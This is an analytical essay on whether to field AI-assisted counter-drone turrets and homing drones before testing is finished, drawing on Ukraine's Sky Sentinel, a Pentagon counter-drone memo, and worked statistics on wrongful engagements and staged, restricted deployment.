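Suppose drones are already attacking the air base when the turret arrives. Friendly aircraft have flown past it 300 times without it firing at them, and the full test of 30,000 passes would take four years. (The figures for the turret and its crew, here and below, are invented.) American rules would let the commander switch it on, because the turret is exempt from senior review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases for weapons that do need it.

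### The case for speed

If the turret would prevent six deaths a year, holding it back for four years of trials would lead to about 24 more deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody holds an inquiry into whether a gun still in testing could have prevented them.

The pressure to field weapons early is greatest in Ukraine. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at the country in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, according to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, from the Ukrainian state-affiliated outlet UNITED24 Media. Missiles are too scarce to use on every drone. The Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a rotating mount, costs about $150,000. It is a close real-world counterpart to the base's turret. Radar gives it a target, and software tracks the drone and calculates how far ahead to aim while an operator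 monitors. The Sky Sentinel was in early combat testing in May 2025, and by October 2026 more than 12 were guarding Kyiv.

Enemies also change their weapons faster than testers can finish a trial. In those 17 months the Sky Sentinel's targets came to include jet-powered drones. A four-year trial that began in 2025 would produce excellent evidence about that year's drones, but the enemy would have newer ones by the time it ended in 2029.

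Combat can quickly show some of what a weapon can do. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, doubted that automated turrets using AI could hit fast jet-powered drones until they did, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. BGNES's *Foreign companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, on experience that "cannot be simulated in a laboratory".

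If the turret is not fielded, human gunners will do the shooting, and they make mistakes too. Ihnat says machine vision can reduce human error during an interception. That is plausible for fast targets, but Defense Express reports no error rate for the turrets or for human gunners.

This reasoning lies behind Hegseth's call to accept more acquisition risk in order to reduce operational risk. In the same November 2025 speech, Scanlon reports, he called speed of delivery "our organizing principle". He also said the Pentagon would be open to buying an "85% solution" and improving it over time, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending, but warns that reforms will fail if they undermine testing.

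For the turret, Hegseth's formula combines two operational risks. Early fielding lowers the risk that an enemy drone will kill someone at the base, but raises the risk that the turret itself will kill someone there.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth applied the argument to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026, which he reissued with corrections on 5 November. Vincent reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such a weapon as a "risk of inaction" and tell Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone hub. If officials have not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

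Much of this is sensible. An official who refuses a weapon should have to consider the harm that refusal may cause. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for everyone to use. This should save bases from repeating each other's work. The memo allows interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk", and does not authorise compromises to public or troop safety.

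But the paperwork favours approval. An official who refuses approval must send the task force a written reason, while the published accounts mention no similar record for an official who grants it. A better form would require separate estimates of the deaths expected from waiting and from wrongful engagements, with the evidence for each.

The deaths expected from waiting will vary enormously between bases. The memo is about protecting American airspace, where Vincent describes a surge of unauthorised drones and fears of foreign surveillance. At a base where drones have only taken photographs, the turret would not yet have prevented any deaths. Even with a wrongful engagement rate of 1 in 10,000, it would kill someone about every three and a half years, if one wrongful firing in five is fatal. Photographs can help prepare an attack, so the turret would have some benefit, but officials would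 have to argue for it separately and not rely on the urgency of defending Kyiv.

Federal agencies have also agreed to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). In April 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General announced, in *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), that it would check how far the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons. Its findings may show what happens in practice.

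### Ukraine as a testing ground

Ukraine offers its front line to foreign arms makers as a place to test weapons, under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Companies send a weapon, give some training online and wait for Ukrainian troops to try it and report back, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Brave1, the state-backed defence technology group that runs the scheme, advertises real-time tests of prototypes on the battlefield (Desmarais, 2025). The first trial, however, took place at a brigade's training ground, where the German company Diehl tried an unmanned ground vehicle, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*.

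Ukraine can also offer combat footage. Up to 12 British companies may train AI on 5 million frames of it without taking the data out of Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, also reports the arrangement. Real footage should help AI handle the smoke, damage and camouflage that clean photographs lack.

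Ukraine has started to add formal tests, in one case after the technology was already in wide use. In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1 announced results from a trial of drones that home in on moving vehicles by themselves. Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), a Russian-language news report, relays the ministry's statement that this was the first large trial of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria, and that hits using AI homing had already risen tenfold since the start of the year.

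Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies took part. Each had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

This test quickly rejects drones that hardly work, but it measures the rest poorly. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 30 percent of the time would pass about one time in five. The published criteria also count only hits, so a drone could pass without showing that it can tell the target from a civilian lorry beside it. The ministry says that a person decides to use these weapons. That reduces the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle but doesn't remove it, because the target is moving and the drone flies the last stretch on its own.

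### The case against

The turret endangers troops at the air base but also protects them. The crew of a visiting allied helicopter, or a family living under the flight path, gets much more of the danger than the protection, and nobody has asked whether they accept it. Kyiv's residents benefit more, since the guns defend their own homes. The objection to early fielding is strongest for a loitering munition sent over someone else's town, where civilians bear the risk of a recognition error and gain nothing in return.

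Wrongful engagements are also hard to detect from combat data. Reports about the Sky Sentinel highlight the drones it has shot down. UNITED24 Media says the turret first has to distinguish a bird from a Shahed, the Russian attack drone, but gives no figure for how often it fails. Friendly aircraft and interceptor drones are also in the sky, because Ukraine sends them against the same raids. If a turret shot down a friendly interceptor at night, its crew might see something fall and record a success, while the interceptor's pilot blamed jamming. Engineers who labeled the turret's footage from the crew's record would then train the next version to make the same mistake.

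Temporary approvals may become permanent. After a few months the base has sent its spare gun crews elsewhere, and withdrawing the turret would leave a gap in its defences. Under the counter-drone memo, officials are to use earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions, so one base's interim approval, based on weak evidence, could become a reason to approve the turret at ten more without another trial. Figures on how many interim approvals expire on time are hard to find, so this concern is based on incentives rather than data. But the Israeli army did keep using its Atalef drones after ten recorded incidents.

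### Lives saved and lives lost at the air base

The turret meets 14,600 harmless objects a year. It prevents six deaths a year, and one wrongful firing in five kills one person.

| Wrongful engagement rate | Wrongful firings a year | Deaths caused a year | Net lives saved a year | Chance of 300 clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 74% |
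| 1 in 490 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 54% |
| 1 in 200 | 73 | 15 | −9 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 146 | 29 | −23 | 5% |

Three hundred clean passes show only that the rate is below about 1 percent, so they can't show whether the turret will cause 0.3 deaths a year or nearly 29. Rates in between are more worrying, because a turret that kills 15 people a year and saves six would pass the test more than one time in five.

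The turret saves more people than it kills if its error rate is below 1 in 490. About 1,460 passes without an error would show that with the usual 95 percent confidence, so the commander doesn't need 30,000. At 20 passes a day, the test would take ten weeks, and about one person would die because of the delay. That is much better than fielding the turret after 300 passes or waiting four years, provided the passes include the bad light and unusual aircraft that cause errors.

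The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If attacks were heavier and the turret prevented 30 deaths a year, a rate of 1 in 100 would roughly break even. On the other hand, soldiers accept some danger to spare civilians, so officials might give each death the turret causes the same weight as five deaths it fails to prevent. The limit would then be about 1 in 2,400, and showing that the turret meets it would take about 7,300 clean passes. Officials can't get that weight from statistics, and whoever approves the turret should write it down before seeing the test results.

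#### Human crews as the baseline

A machine doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement, since human crews make mistakes too, as people who favour early fielding often point out. But human crews also shoot down hostile drones, and the comparison has to count the lives this saves. Suppose gunners at the base would prevent three deaths a year and wrongly fire at 1 in 5,000 harmless objects, killing about 0.6 people a year. They would save a net 2.4 lives a year. To do better, the turret would have to wrongly fire at fewer than about 1 in 815 harmless objects, a stricter limit than the 1 in 490 needed to be better than having no gun at all.

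Testers should measure the human crew's error rate rather than guess it. They can fly the same friendly aircraft past a crew with an unloaded gun and count the wrong decisions. They should test both tired and rested crews, using the equipment the base already owns. Without that measurement, the argument that humans also make mistakes applies to every weapon, so it can't help a buyer choose between two.

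### Restricted fielding

The commander can also use the turret in a limited way while testing continues. Each restriction reduces the harm a bad turret could do or helps people discover sooner that it is bad.

**A narrower operating envelope** improves safety the most. Suppose the turret may fire automatically only during alerts, which average an hour a day, and the base closes its airspace for them. Harmless objects then arrive at a rate of two a day instead of 40, so the turret encounters about 30 a year in automatic mode. Even if those 30 are so unusual that it wrongly fires at one in ten, it would cause about 0.6 deaths a year. If most attacks come during alerts, the turret would keep most of its benefit. On these numbers, it is worth using in a raid after only 300 clean passes.

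The restriction fails if an attack comes without warning, or if a tired crew leaves the turret in automatic mode afterwards. A timer that ends automatic fire after an hour would help with the second problem. Ukraine limits its turrets' exposure in a similar way by choosing where to put them. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukraine installed 12 turrets where Russian jet-powered drones were most active, including around Kyiv. Ukraine also closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so the turrets' record there is weak evidence of how they would perform at a base with normal air traffic. Crews need to rehearse any restriction, because the improvised standby rule for Patriot launchers in 2003 led to the death of an American pilot.

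**Requiring human confirmation at first** protects friendly aircraft and also produces test data, because the turret records what it would do about every object before the operator answers. Five turrets at five similar bases would log 200 harmless objects a day, reaching 30,000 in five months instead of four years. Someone must later identify each object from transponder and radar records, and five months may not cover every season. Still, this is the best way to shorten the wait.

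Operator confirmation is too slow against 20 drones at once, so the commander would want automatic fire in raids. Confirmation also fails when operators approve whatever the software recommends. The US Army tried requiring confirmation with the Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, but crews in later trials still shot down friendly aircraft.

**Starting with few turrets** limits the damage from a shared fault. At a rate of 1 in 100 and with no other restriction, five turrets would kill about 146 people a year and 100 would kill about 2,900. However, rare errors take longer to appear with fewer turrets, and a small deployment provides little evidence of how larger groups interact. Kyiv's deployment is small, with more than 12 turrets in the city and another 8 due in the surrounding region, according to UNITED24, the state fundraising platform that helped pay for them. Limited funding may explain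 this as much as caution does, since the developers estimate that one city needs 10 to 30.

Keeping one software version lets the evidence accumulate, but it becomes dangerous when the enemy changes tactics and the old version can no longer stop the drones. The base could then install an emergency update and return to human confirmation until engineers have replayed the recorded encounters and testers have flown new passes. Under the counter-drone memo, the services are not to repeat the safety review of a weapon whose configuration and use have stayed the same, unless a significant change introduces a new danger. The rule's effect depends largely on whether officials treat a retrained classifier as a new configuration, and a move from an air base to a port as a new use case.

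**Mandatory incident reports** should cover shots, near misses and wrong recommendations that an operator refused, and should include the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates. Crews can't report errors they never noticed, so an outside team should also check a random sample of recordings. The Senate committee's proposed repository would collect such reports. According to Digital State UA, Test in Ukraine gives companies structured reports with performance data and user comments. These help designers, but the description doesn't mention wrongful engagements.

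**A threshold for withdrawal** works best if officials set it before the weapon is first fired. Suppose one turret fires automatically at all hours for 90 days, and two wrongful firings in that time return it to human confirmation. A turret that just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 would reach this threshold by chance about 5 percent of the time. One at the break-even rate of 1 in 490 would reach it more than 99 percent of the time, after about 24 days on average. A turret at 1 in 100 would usually reach it in about five days.

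Because the rule stops the turret after two wrongful firings, a faulty turret would cause an average of 0.4 deaths before withdrawal, however high its error rate. This is a strong argument for early but limited fielding. But if each of 100 bases waits for its own two incidents, the average rises to 40 deaths across all the bases. Bases should therefore pool their counts and set one threshold for the whole group. For five turrets, a threshold of five wrongful firings in 90 days would give a similar rate of false alarms to the two-firing rule for one turret.

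The rule also depends on people noticing each wrongful firing and obeying the threshold when it is inconvenient. Governments have grounded weapons before, as the US Air Force did with the YFQ-42A and Israel with its attack drones, but they made those decisions after an accident. A commander in mid-campaign could easily decide that the second helicopter "doesn't count", so someone outside the base should do the counting.

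**Retesting before each extension** prevents a small trial from quietly turning into a general deployment. A plan for the turret might look like this.

| Stage | Automatic fire allowed | Turrets | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In mass raids, with the airspace closed | 5 | 6,000 harmless objects logged without a wrong recommendation |
| 2 | During any alert, with the airspace closed | 5 | 30,000 logged in all without a wrong recommendation, and a trial against an opposing team |
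| 3 | At any hour | 5 | Fewer than five wrongful firings in 90 days |
| 4 | At any hour | 20 | New passes at each new base before its turret fires automatically |

The approval for each stage should expire on a fixed date, so that the turret leaves automatic mode unless officials renew it. The European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU* describes a similar check already in place in an EU scheme with Ukraine, where only teams that win the first phase go on to operational experiments. Such a check is useful only if the test is rigorous. If officials could move the turret to the next stage after two good results out of three, they would be extending its use on almost no evidence about the aircraft it must not shoot.
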